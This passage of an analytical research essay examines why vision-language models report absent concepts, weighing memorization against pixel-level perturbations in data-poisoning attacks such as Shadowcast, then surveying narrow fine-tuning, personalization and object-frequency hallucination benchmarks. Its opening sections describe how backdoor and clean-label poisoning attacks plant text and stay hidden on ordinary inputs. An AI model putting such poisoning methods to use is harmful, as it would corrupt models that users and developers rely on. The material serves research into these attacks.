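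General benchmarks can't replace these tests, because a model can insert a planted phrase into almost every answer and still score almost as well on a standard measure. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes a backdoor attack whose training includes a term that keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary images close to that of an unpoisoned model. When the researchers replaced this term with the usual training objective, the planted text appeared in the answers for 98.3% of images without the trigger. The captions for those images still scored 109.5 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 115.0 for the full method.

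The same paper also tests a version of Shadowcast, whose planted text appeared for every image with the trigger and for none without it. The CIDEr score was 104.9 on ordinary images but 6.9 on those with the trigger, so the model was apparently producing the planted text instead of describing those images. A model can evidently replay planted text almost entirely and still do so only when the image calls for it. But this test used a trigger, so it doesn't show how the original attack affects responses to photographs of other politicians.

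Removing the pixel changes may also weaken memorization. Training raises the score of a correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose a model gives Biden's name a probability of 0.9 for an ordinary photograph of him and 0.02 for one altered so that its features resemble Trump's. With the same caption, 1 − p is 0.1 for the ordinary photograph and 0.98 for the altered one. The altered example teaches a false link, but it also trains the model about ten times as strongly to produce the name. A researcher would therefore have to measure memorization separately in both models, for instance by checking how readily each one completes the planted captions.

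Such an experiment would take fairly little compute, and Xu and colleagues have released their code. They used eight doses, from 5 to 200 planted pairs. Three runs with the pixel changes and three without at each dose would make 48 runs per task, each with only 28 or 29 weight updates. Leaving images unaltered also saves an average of 86 seconds of preparation per image. Repeated runs are necessary because, with 200 test photographs, sampling error alone can shift the difference between two success rates near 50% by about 10 percentage points.

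### Evidence that the pixel changes matter

Shadowcast was less successful against LLaVA-1.5 when Xu and colleagues prepared the images with a different model's encoder. Similarly, when they attacked MiniGPT-v2, images prepared with LLaVA-1.5 were less effective overall than images prepared with MiniGPT-v2 itself. This suggests that the first result did not occur simply because the other models were worse at preparing images.

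On both models, the attack worked better when the images had been prepared with the model's own encoder. Memorized captions alone would not explain this difference, so it is probably the best evidence in the Shadowcast paper that the pixel changes contribute to the attack.

The test with a mismatched encoder also limits how much of the attack's success memorization can explain. Unless mismatched pixel changes somehow hinder the attack, it would succeed no more often with unaltered images than with a mismatched encoder. Xu and colleagues describe the mismatched attacks as generally still potent, so this limit is high. Memorization's true contribution could be anywhere between zero and the mismatched success rate, depending on how well pixel changes made for one encoder also fool another.

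Jian and Yang's experiments with preference training support the same conclusion, since hundreds of unaltered pairs produced almost no errors. Their method normally ranks candidate examples by a score and plants the best ones, so the selection might explain much of its success. To test this, they chose examples at random and kept the pixel changes. The method still succeeded substantially more often than with random noise, so the pixel changes had a large effect even without the selection.

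*CBV* (2026) describes an attack that makes the planted images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. This puts more of the trigger's features into each image than adding noise fitted to one encoder does. The paper reports that the attack succeeds more often than earlier clean-label attacks and is less sensitive to differences between the attacker's model and the victim's. One would expect both results if the features in the planted images drive these attacks, although *CBV* also relies on a trigger.

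Memorization could still be a second cause. Two answers that Xu and colleagues printed from the warning-light task suggest that both processes can shape a single sentence. When asked about two different check engine lights, the poisoned model gave nearly identical answers, saying that the low fuel light on the dashboard meant the car needed refuelling soon. The only difference was that it called one of the lights orange, as the clean model had. The model seems to have fitted a detail from the picture into a learned sentence, though it might also have picked up the colour from planted captions.

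### Whether both explanations hold at different doses

A simplified model of training shows how Ho and colleagues and Xu and colleagues could both be right. Suppose that the encoder is frozen, as it was in Shadowcast, and that the rest of the network computes the score for Biden's name as a weighted sum of the image's features. One training step on a planted image with features φ_p then changes the score for a test image with features φ_t by

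η · (1 − p) · (φ_p · φ_t)

where η is the learning rate, p is the probability the model gives the name on the planted image, and the last factor is large when the two images have similar features. Real language models are not weighted sums, but the formula is a reasonable guide while the weights change only slightly.

Consider a test photograph of Trump. Say its similarity to an altered photograph of Biden is 0.9 and its similarity to an unaltered one is 0.6. If the model gives Biden's name a probability of 0.05 on the altered photograph and 0.5 on the unaltered one, the pushes are

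- altered: 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86
- unaltered: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

The attacker would need nearly three times as many unaltered pairs to have the same total effect on the model. If 30 altered pairs were enough, the attacker would need about 86 unaltered ones, which is within the range Xu and colleagues used. The attack would therefore depend on the pixel changes at 30 pairs but might work without them at 200.

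These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to how reliably the model already recognizes Biden. If it gave his name a probability of 0.95 on an ordinary photograph, the unaltered push would be only 0.03 and the attacker would need about 855 pairs. Even the more favourable calculation underestimates the number of pairs needed, because the push weakens as the model assigns his name a higher probability on the unaltered photographs. A testable prediction is that unaltered examples cause more errors when the destination concept is new to the model than when the model already recognizes it reliably.

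Jian and Yang's results don't settle what happens at high doses. Their models had nearly ten times as many exposures to planted pairs as Shadowcast needed, but at one-tenth of the learning rate. The dose is about the same in both cases if it is calculated as exposures times learning rate, a crude measure because the two training objectives differ. Unaltered pairs may therefore still cause errors with more training or a higher learning rate, as Ho and colleagues' account would require.

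### Resemblance between the concepts

The last factor in the formula also covers ordinary resemblance. Trump and Biden are both older politicians who usually wear suits, and the two warning lights are both small symbols on a dashboard. A model that learns to output "Biden" for one such man might output it for another with no pixel changes, and would do so less often for a child or a farmer. In that case, memorization would cause the error, but only for concepts that look alike.

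Resemblance may also explain part of the junk food result. In a worked example for their human evaluators, Xu and colleagues used a picture of a hamburger, tomatoes and cucumbers. When a poisoned model lists vegetables for a picture like this, some of them may really be there. The features of a hamburger with salad also overlap with those of a healthy meal, so the model has less to learn before it calls the food healthy.

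Jian and Yang's tasks included two pairs of very similar concepts: red and blue cars, and red and green traffic lights. Training on unaltered pictures of blue cars did not make their models call red cars blue. So resemblance alone was not enough to cause this error under their conditions, although each of their examples also taught the model to reject the wrong colour, which Shadowcast's captions did not do.

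Resemblance should increase attack success whether the cause is the memorized concept or the image perturbation, so a correlation between them would not show which cause is responsible. The attacker can change each pixel by only a small amount, and moving the features of a Biden photograph to those of a Trump photograph should take less change than moving them to those of a bicycle. Testing models trained on unaltered images rules out the perturbation as the cause. If these models falsely report Biden less often as the people in the test photographs look less like him, they are generalizing a memorized concept through resemblance.

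### Images with text compared with text alone

Ho and colleagues' second finding, that multimodal data makes memorization worse, is hard to test fairly because removing the images changes the task. If every training example has the same instruction ("Describe the image") and no image, a model can't link a particular caption to a particular input and can only learn which words are common across all the captions. A model that receives the photographs can link each caption to its photograph, and it may seem to memorize more for that reason alone.

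A fairer comparison would give the text-only model a written description in place of each photograph. Both models would start from the same language model and train on the same captions for the same number of updates. The researcher would also need a reference model for each, because a vision-language model can name Biden from a new photograph without having memorized any training example. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) makes this point about CLIP, where an apparent memory of an object can come from general correlations between images and captions. If M is a model's score on a memorization test and R is the score of a reference model trained without the planted examples, the effect of using images is

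(M_image − R_image) − (M_text − R_text)

The direction of this difference is hard to predict. A photograph contains many unique details, such as a particular podium or backdrop, that a model could use as cues for recalling the caption. But a photograph also makes much of its caption predictable, so the model has less to memorize. Which effect is larger might depend on the captions, because a model can predict a generic description from the picture but not a stock phrase such as "the current U.S. president".

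Shadowcast and the text backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted through fine-tuning needed similar numbers of examples, which gives no sign of a large difference between images and text. The comparison is loose, however, because the studies used different models, learning rates and tasks, and the text backdoors had the advantage of a rare trigger.

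## Fine-tuning on honest but narrow data

Most narrow fine-tuning datasets have not been tampered with by an attacker. A company may train a model on photographs of its own products, or a user may teach one to recognize a pet, and all the captions will be accurate. Because the images are also unaltered, such data offer a simpler test of the memorization account. If heavy exposure to a concept is enough to make a model report it where it is absent, models trained on these data should make that error too.

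Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled experiment of this kind in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaVA on one image-classification dataset at a time, then tested it on others. "Catastrophic forgetting" means a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task.

### One dataset at a time

Zhai and colleagues trained the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA on four datasets for up to three epochs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship, and CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet have 100 classes each. They paired each training image with a question and an answer in a fixed form, such as "The object is a(n) airplane." In some runs they trained only the connector, and in others they also trained the language model with LoRA. They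 kept the vision encoder frozen in every run.

To test a model, they showed it an image and asked it to choose exactly one label from a list of the test dataset's labels. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the answer matched the true label. The test images were a random 20% of each dataset's training images, so a model's score on its own fine-tuning dataset partly measures memory of those images. Its scores on the other three datasets aren't affected by this overlap.

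The table gives some of the results for the smaller model, as the percentage of correct answers.

| Weights trained | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 47.3 | 40.8 | 36.2 |
| Connector | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 31.5 |
| Connector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
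| Connector and LoRA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Connector and LoRA | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Connector and LoRA | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 7.0 |

After three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning, every model scored above 92% on its own dataset. Their wrong answers on other datasets often came from the fine-tuning labels. When Zhai and colleagues showed an airplane to the model trained on MNIST, it answered "The airplane is 8." The model trained on CIFAR-100 called an airplane a butterfly. A model trained for one epoch on miniImageNet mistook a cat for a black-footed ferret, a deer for a white wolf and a frog for a rhinoceros beetle, although none of these labels was among the options in the prompt.

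So honest data can produce hallucinations that are predictable from the training labels. But the exposure was much heavier than in the experiments with planted concepts. These datasets contain tens of thousands of images, and all the training answers came from a short list in a single format.

### Forgetting an answer and repeating a learned one

Accuracy can drop because the model stops giving the right word or because it adds a word from its fine-tuning data. "The airplane is 8" contains both the right word and a learned one, while calling a frog a rhinoceros beetle replaces the right word with a learned one. A model that answered "an object" would have lost the right word without hallucinating.

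Zhai and colleagues also graded the same models with CLIP, which helps to separate these cases. They used it to turn each answer and each possible label into a vector, then counted the answer as correct if the nearest label was the true one. GPT-3.5 marked "The airplane is 8" wrong, but this method gives it credit because the sentence is closer to "airplane" than to "frog" or "truck". The table compares the two methods on the smaller model after three epochs.

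| Model | MNIST-trained, tested on CIFAR-10: GPT-3.5 | Same answers: CLIP | CIFAR-10-trained, tested on CIFAR-100: GPT-3.5 | Same answers: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.7% | 68.1% | 34.5% | 44.9% |
| Connector trained | 9.3% | 80.9% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| Connector and LoRA trained | 7.0% | 62.0% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

GPT-3.5's grades indicated that the model lost nearly all its ability to name objects after training on digits, but CLIP's scores indicated that the version with the trained connector had improved. This is probably because its answers still contained the right noun, along with a digit or a nonsensical phrase. The model had forgotten little, and most of the apparent loss came from repeating learned answers.

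The model trained on CIFAR-10 with LoRA did badly under both methods, so here the learned labels had mostly replaced the right ones. This fits with how similar the datasets are. "Dog" and "fox" compete for the same place in the sentence, whereas a digit is not a plausible name for an airplane, so the model could add a digit without dropping the noun.

Neither method counts hallucinations directly. Zhai and colleagues came closest when they listed the most frequent answers for ten miniImageNet classes from a model they had trained on CIFAR-10 with LoRA for three epochs. In every class, at least 92% of the answers were CIFAR-10 labels. The model labeled Arctic foxes as dogs 73.5% of the time, cats 17.7% and deer 4.4%. It labeled African hunting dogs as deer 24.2% of the time.

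Zhai and colleagues call all these answers hallucinations, which seems too broad. Seven of the ten classes are breeds of domestic dog, and "dog" is a true but imprecise description of a French bulldog. "Ship" is likewise true of an aircraft carrier. The model had apparently learned to answer with one of ten words and picked the one that best matched the picture. Its answer was a hallucination when none of the words fitted, as with the Arctic fox.

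The answers also depended on the image, so a uniform increase in the probability of "dog" can't explain them. The model answered "dog" for 98.3% of Tibetan mastiffs but "ship" or "airplane" for all the aircraft carriers. It seems more likely that the model memorized concepts and produces them when an image resembles them. However, CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so no single concept was overrepresented relative to the other nine. The data overrepresented all ten labels compared with everything else the model might need to name.

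### Training length, variety and the choice of weights

The effect of longer training depended on which part of the model was trained. When only the connector was trained, one epoch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 improved accuracy on the other dataset, but the gains then shrank or disappeared. Zhai and colleagues suggest that early training improves the match between visual features and words, and that overfitting follows. When the language model was fine-tuned with LoRA, nearly all the loss of accuracy had occurred by the end of the first epoch. The table has no earlier measurements, so it doesn't show how many examples it took to cause that loss.

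The models trained on MNIST digits had the narrowest data, and the version in which only the connector was trained lost accuracy on all three photographic datasets within one epoch. Zhai and colleagues conclude that varied fine-tuning data reduce forgetting. However, MNIST is less varied than the other datasets and, unlike them, contains no images of objects.

Their separate experiments on CLIP, which did train the vision encoder, give a cleaner comparison. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images at the same resolution and differ mainly in the number of classes. Before fine-tuning, CLIP classified 78.5% of miniImageNet images correctly. After five epochs, its accuracy was 27.1% if it had trained on CIFAR-10 and 62.6% if it had trained on CIFAR-100. CLIP picks from the labels the tester supplies, so it can't repeat a fine-tuning label that isn't on the list. The drop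 in accuracy was therefore real forgetting, and training on ten times as many classes prevented most of it. It is less clear whether variety protects as well against repeated answers, because LLaVA with LoRA did about as badly on CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-100 as it did on CIFAR-100 after training on CIFAR-10.

The bigger LLaVA was sometimes less affected, but its size did not protect it consistently. After three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning on MNIST, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.7% to 38.1%, while the smaller model's fell to 7.0%. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 instead reduced the bigger model's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 3.2%.

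### Newer models

The closest to a replication on later models comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that models trained to count start describing ordinary pictures as counts. They trained LLaVA-OneVision to identify bird species, then to count, then to answer questions about medical images, and tested it on eight unrelated benchmarks after each stage.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole model on bird identification, its average score on the unrelated benchmarks stayed at about 76.4%, even though the task, like Zhai and colleagues', asks for a single class name. Training it next on counting reduced the average to 62.7%. Accuracy on the medical questions, which the model had not yet trained on, fell from 34.8% to 3.7%, perhaps because the model answered many of them with numbers.

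The result for birds suggests that newer models can learn a narrow set of names without general damage, but it doesn't rule out targeted hallucinations. The benchmarks mostly cover charts, documents, diagrams and scenes. A model that gave every unfamiliar bird the name of a species from its training data would lose few points on them. Zhai and colleagues' test would have detected this error, because it required models to name things absent from the fine-tuning data.

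The third stage, training on medical questions, helps to distinguish forgetting from repetition. It brought the average on the unrelated benchmarks back up to 73.9%, although medical images contain nothing that could reteach a model to read charts. The probability of number words in ordinary captions fell at the same time. In one example, the original model described a pair of knitted boots with orange soles. After training on counting, a version with only its feed-forward layers changed wrote that there were two boots. After the medical questions, it described their trim. Medical training could hardly have restored the ability to describe boots if counting had erased it. The pattern is better explained by a prior for counts that rose during counting training and fell again during later training.

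The models drifted by different amounts depending on which weights Zhu and colleagues trained. The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points, after a sequence of five tasks.

| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | −23.3 | −35.9 | −24.6 |
| Self-attention projections only | −0.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |

Freezing the last five of the 28 layers in LLaVA-OneVision's language model also prevented most of the loss, and the model still learned the new tasks about as well. LoRA helped too, with an average of 75.6% after the counting stage compared with 62.7% for full training, though the LoRA model counted somewhat less accurately. LoRA evidently doesn't guarantee protection, since Zhai and colleagues' worst results came from models that used it. The two studies differ in many ways, so the learning rate, the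 amount of data or the model itself could explain the different results.

Qwen2.5-VL (2025), the newest of the three, started with higher scores than the others but still lost 24.6 points, so better general ability did not eliminate the problem.

### Teaching a model one person or object

Of all the uses of fine-tuning, personalization comes closest to overrepresenting a single concept. A user supplies a few photographs of a friend, a pet or a cup, and the model has to recognize that person, animal or object in new pictures. The concept is new to the model and almost never appears in the images the model later receives.

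In *Yo'LLaVA*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2024) taught LLaVA-1.5-13B a concept from about five photographs. They added a new word for the concept and 16 vectors to describe it, then trained only those vectors and the weights that determine when the model outputs the new word. MyVLM, also from 2024, trains a separate recognizer for each concept outside the language model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 40 concepts by asking the model whether each one appeared in a photograph. The model correctly said yes for 94.9% of the 333 photographs that showed the concept, and wrongly said yes for 10.2% of the 13,320 that didn't. These rates imply about 316 correct recognitions and 1,360 false ones, so fewer than one "yes" in five would have been right. Nguyen and colleagues report the average of the two accuracies, 92.4%, which doesn't show that most "yes" answers would have been wrong. *Ego* (2026),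 which describes a later personalization method, argues for counting false recognitions across all test images because personal concepts are rare in practice.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an untrained LLaVA, giving it a short written description of the concept instead. It wrongly answered yes 9.7% of the time, almost as often as the trained model, and missed more of the real appearances. So on this test, training was not the main reason for false recognition. A description such as "a yellow-white plush shaped like a dog" fits many objects, and training apparently helped the model recognize the concept without greatly reducing false recognition.

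Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2025) found more errors with a harder test in *Personalization Toolkit*, using frames from videos of people and their belongings. For each object, they collected frames from its own videos in which it was out of view, frames from other objects' videos, and AI-generated pictures of similar objects. They compared Yo'LLaVA and MyVLM with their own method, PeKit, which requires no training. PeKit cuts the object out of the reference photographs, stores its visual features and searches for a close match among the objects in a new picture. The table shows how often each method reported the object as present.

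| Test images | MyVLM | Yo'LLaVA | PeKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 88.1% | 87.1% | 69.0% |
| Absent, other objects' videos | 85.4% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| Absent, the object's own videos | 95.3% | 38.1% | 4.0% |
| Absent, generated look-alikes | 45.8% | 38.6% | 40.7% |

MyVLM answered "yes" for almost everything except the generated pictures, so its errors look like a general bias towards "yes". Yo'LLaVA's errors are more informative. It was more than twice as likely to report an absent object as present when the picture showed the surroundings where people had filmed that object. An obvious explanation is that the model had learned the background of the training photographs as part of the concept. That would be memorization in a fairly strict sense, because the sofa behind a cup provides no information about the cup's appearance.

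PeKit discards the background, so its low rates are consistent with this explanation. They don't prove that training causes the errors, because PeKit also uses a different vision encoder and misses the object more often. A better control would be to train Yo'LLaVA on the same photographs with the backgrounds removed.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Small-Large Collaboration*, noticed that several personalized models seemed to rely on the reference photographs instead of the current picture. They tested for the same kind of overfitting with questions whose correct answers contradict misleading cues in the training photographs. Yo'LLaVA answered 71.3% of these questions correctly, but LLaVA given a written description instead of training scored about the same, 72.5%. Yo'LLaVA answered 92.9% of ordinary questions about the same concepts correctly. The lower score on the questions with misleading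 cues does not show that training caused the errors, because those questions may be difficult for LLaVA or the description may contain the same cues.

### What negative examples change

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model trained only on pictures of a concept can learn to answer "yes" whenever it is asked if the concept is present. They therefore added about 100 random images without the concept, for which the right answer was "no". The model could still mistake any yellow stuffed animal for the user's own, so they also added about 100 hard negatives, which are images of similar but different things.

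Adding hard negatives raised the average accuracy on images with and without the concept from 75.4% to 91.4%. This is one of the largest effects of any change to the data in this group of studies, and it did not require fewer photographs of the concept. A simple explanation is that a feature the concept shares with the negatives, such as yellow fur, no longer predicts "yes", so the model has to rely on something more specific. But adding these images also roughly doubled the number of negatives, so the comparison can't show whether their similarity to the concept mattered. The average also doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer false recognitions.

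The same problem occurs in models that do not generate text. *Personalized OVSS* (2025) trained an image-segmentation model, which labels the regions of a picture, to find one user's bird. The model then also labelled other birds as "my bird". The remedy was again to teach the model what the concept was not, here by having it learn a separate mask for everything else.

Negative examples only reduce errors on images that resemble them. Yo'LLaVA's hard negatives were images from a web collection that resembled the training photographs as a whole. If the concept was a user's cup, the negatives were unlikely to include that user's own kitchen table without it, and Seifi and colleagues found many errors in that sort of picture. *MC-LLaVA* (2025) teaches several concepts at once and covers slightly more cases by using images of the other concepts from the same setting as negatives. *Gate-and-Merge*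 (2026) trains and tests on hard negatives collected with the same search procedure, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model handles pictures that the search would not find.

Collecting negatives also takes a lot of work. *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalized models, lists as a drawback that Yo'LLaVA and MC-LLaVA depend on large sets of them. Ordinary captioning datasets usually have no explicit negatives, because people seldom mention what is missing from a picture. Shadowcast's planted captions, for instance, described Biden but never stated that he was absent from another photograph. Personalization experiments with negatives may therefore underestimate how often ordinary narrow fine-tuning leads to false reports.

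The format of the question also matters. "Can you see if the cup is in this photo?" names the concept, so a model biased towards "yes" can easily say the cup is there when it isn't. To make the same error in an open description, the model must mention the concept unprompted. Nguyen and colleagues found that Yo'LLaVA's captions always named the object in photographs that showed it, but this measure can't detect false mentions in photographs without it.

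### Text-only evidence on new and frequent facts

Honest fine-tuning data can also cause errors by teaching a model to answer when it should not. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with text alone. They asked two language models, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, a large set of trivia questions, and built a training set from each model's answers by keeping the correct ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They fine-tuned the 7B model on each set separately. The set from the 13B model contained more answers that the 7B model did not know.

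On 17,524 new questions, the 7B model gave more wrong answers after training on the 13B model's set, at every training length.

| Epochs | Wrong answers, trained on its own set | Wrong answers, trained on the 13B model's set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 |

Wee and Baghdadi conclude that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. Their design can't fully establish this, because the 13B model's set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know". A model trained on that set would attempt more questions even if it already knew all the answers, and it did give more correct answers. The number of attempts alone doesn't explain the whole difference, since after five epochs 13.2% of attempted answers were wrong, compared with 6.1%, but the additional questions were probably harder. The number of wrong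 answers also rose and fell without a clear trend, so these runs provide no evidence that longer training makes guessing worse.

Something similar could happen with images. If a caption names the breed of a dog that is only a blur in the picture, the model can't predict the breed from the image features and has to learn to name one anyway. The resulting errors would not necessarily repeat concepts from the fine-tuning data, however. Wee and Baghdadi counted wrong answers of all kinds, without checking whether they came from that data. Their experiment concerns a general tendency to guess, which could make a memorized concept more likely to appear but wouldn't determine which concept appears.

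Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a common fact displaces a rarer one that applies to the question. Wee and Baghdadi mention a closely related cause of error from earlier research, in which a model answers a similar question that it is more confident about instead of the one it was asked.

As with false reports of umbrellas in a blurry image, frequency matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose that the training data contain R examples of a frequent concept for each example of a rare one, and that an input showing the rare concept fits it L times better than it fits the frequent one. A model that weighs both correctly gives the frequent concept a probability of

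R / (R + L)

If L is 20, this probability is about 5% when the two concepts are equally common, 33% when R is 10, and 83% when R is 100. Variety in the data lowers R. Hard negatives raise L by teaching the model to use the details that distinguish the two concepts.

In a text question, the evidence for the correct answer comes only from the wording. A clear photograph usually provides much more evidence, so a vision-language model should tolerate a larger imbalance in its training data before it wrongly gives the more common answer. That advantage disappears if fine-tuning changes how the language model uses the evidence. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which contains dogs but no foxes, so the ratio of dog to fox examples had no upper limit. The frozen encoder produced the same features for an Arctic fox as before, but the fine-tuned model called most Arctic foxes dogs.

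## Frequency counts and masked-object tests on trained models

Researchers can also look for signs of overrepresentation in models that others have trained. They can't vary the training data, but they can count which absent objects a model reports and check whether those objects are common in the data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) did this with MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs labeled for 80 kinds of object. Developers had built much of the early instruction data from MSCOCO.

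### Common objects and their companions

Li, Du and colleagues tested whether models hallucinate objects that are frequent in the instruction data, and whether they hallucinate objects that often accompany those in the image. They collected image descriptions from four models and calculated a hit ratio, the share of an image's hallucinated objects that are among the k most frequent objects in the data, averaged over all images. For co-occurrence, they ranked objects by how often they appear with a particular object, such as a dining table.

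| Model | Hallucinations among the 10 most frequent objects | Among the 30 most frequent | Among the 10 most frequent companions of a dining table |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 75% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 68% | 56% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42% | 67% | 57% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 72% | 56% |

The association between how often an object appears and how often it is hallucinated is strong. If the models had picked absent objects at random from the 80 kinds, the ten most frequent would have made up about 12.5% of the hallucinations, or slightly less, because common objects are absent from fewer images and so have fewer chances to be hallucinated.

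The researchers then built a benchmark, POPE, around these patterns. Each of its three versions has six yes-or-no questions about each of 500 images, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random in the first version, from the most frequent objects in the dataset in the second, and from the objects that most often appear with those in the image in the third. The model InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of the absent objects in the first version, 31% in the second and 45% in the third, as calculated from its published scores. In each version, it recognized 93–94% of the objects that were present.

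LLaVA answered "yes" to 95–99% of the POPE questions, so its errors provide almost no information about which concepts it had learned too strongly.

### Why the counts cannot settle the cause

Researchers can check whether training data shape the errors by giving the same pictures to models with different training. Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, did this with MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on 2,000 MSCOCO images. MiniGPT-4 most often hallucinated clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often hallucinated people and cars. The two models shared only one of their ten most frequently hallucinated objects and nine of their top twenty. For pictures of kitchens, they shared three of the top ten.

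The pictures alone can't explain these differences, since both models were given the same ones. But the models also differ in their vision encoders and language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Hu and colleagues also did not check whether each model's most frequent errors were especially common in its own training data.

Their list of training datasets also complicates the POPE result. It includes MSCOCO for mPLUG-Owl but not for MiniGPT-4, which was trained on other collections of images from the web. Yet MiniGPT-4's hallucinations matched the frequent MSCOCO objects as closely as LLaVA's did, most likely because people, chairs and cars are common in most collections of photographs, and in text too. A count of objects in MSCOCO therefore measures how common they are in general, and it can't show that a model learned the error from one particular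 dataset. The count also misses some errors, such as those involving clouds and sky, which are not among the 80 labelled objects.

Later studies have confirmed the association without resolving this problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) found that 25.9% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated were the object that most often co-occurs with something actually in the picture, and 67.9% were among the top five. It also reports that 98% co-occurred with a correct object, but this means little because most everyday objects appear together somewhere in a large dataset. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) examined two models that describe three-dimensional scans of rooms. Their hallucination rate for an object closely followed the share of scenes that contained it. The paper suggests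 that the models tend to repeat the most common objects, which would be a raised prior rather than memorization of a concept.

The model's own words are another possible cause. Once a caption mentions a table, the language model may add chairs because the two words often occur together, even if the image shows no chairs. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) found that, in two sets of results, 20% and 16% of hallucinated objects were the ones that most often occur with an object the model had already mentioned. Zhou et al. (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that hallucinations were also more common later in the text and when the model was uncertain about a word. Descriptions often mention commonly co-occurring objects late, so these factors are hard to separate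 by counting.

*Causal-LLaVA* (2025) criticizes earlier work for showing only a statistical link, and proposes that training on objects that appear together makes the model's internal representations of them overlap. This mechanism is plausible, but the overlap is also a correlation. Testing for causation requires changing either the training data or the image.

### Masking an object in a training image

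*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPEv2, a benchmark published at the AAAI conference in 2026. It contains 500 images from the MSCOCO training set and a counterfactual copy of each with one object hidden under a black rectangle. The model has to say whether the object is in each image, which makes 1,000 questions. The correct answer is "yes" for every original and "no" for every copy.

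They chose objects that covered 5–25% of the image, so that the mask would hide something noticeable without removing most of the scene. When several objects qualified, they chose the one rarest in the images collected so far, to balance the types of objects. Human annotators then checked that the masked object was no longer visible.

The table shows how often each model answered that the object was present. The last column is the difference between the two rates, which measures how much the mask changed the model's answers overall.

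| Model | "Yes," object visible | "Yes," object masked | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 51.0% | 44.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 49.0% | 45.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-MoF-13B | 89.8% | 47.2% | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 33.8% | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% | 34.2% | 60.2 |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4% | 35.6% | 53.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 35.8% | 49.0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 34.8% | 52.2 |
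| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 5.8% | 82.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 22.2% | 74.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 35.8% | 58.8 |

Most of the models still reported the hidden object in at least a third of the masked images. The researchers conclude that the size of the language model matters little and that better image processing matters more. The first conclusion doesn't fit the Qwen2-VL results, where the rate of false reports rose from 5.8% in the smallest model to 35.8% in the largest. A bigger model might remember more of its training images, but it might also be better at guessing what the rectangle hides.

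The paper's abstract states that models hallucinate more on images they saw during training. The evidence comes from one model, LLaVA-1.5, which the researchers also tested on MSCOCO validation images masked in the same way. It had a higher F1 score (a combined measure of how many present objects it found and how many of its "yes" answers were right) on these unseen images. The paper charts the scores but doesn't state the size of the gap in the text. If both sets had 500 masked images and the model falsely said "yes" about half the time, a difference of up to about six percentage points in that rate could easily be chance. The researchers didn't report this comparison for the other ten models, so those scores show how the models handle masked images but not whether earlier exposure made them worse.

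POPEv2 also doesn't test overrepresentation, because its rule for choosing objects favours rare ones. A version that compared frequent and rare objects of similar size would come closer to testing the claim that fine-tuning on too many examples of a concept leads to false reports of it.

### Memory, surroundings or a habit of saying yes

In one published example, the rectangle covers a laptop in front of a woman and a girl, and three models answer that the laptop is there. The models may have memorized this photograph during training, may infer the laptop from the way the two people are sitting, as a human might, or may tend to answer "yes" to any question of this form.

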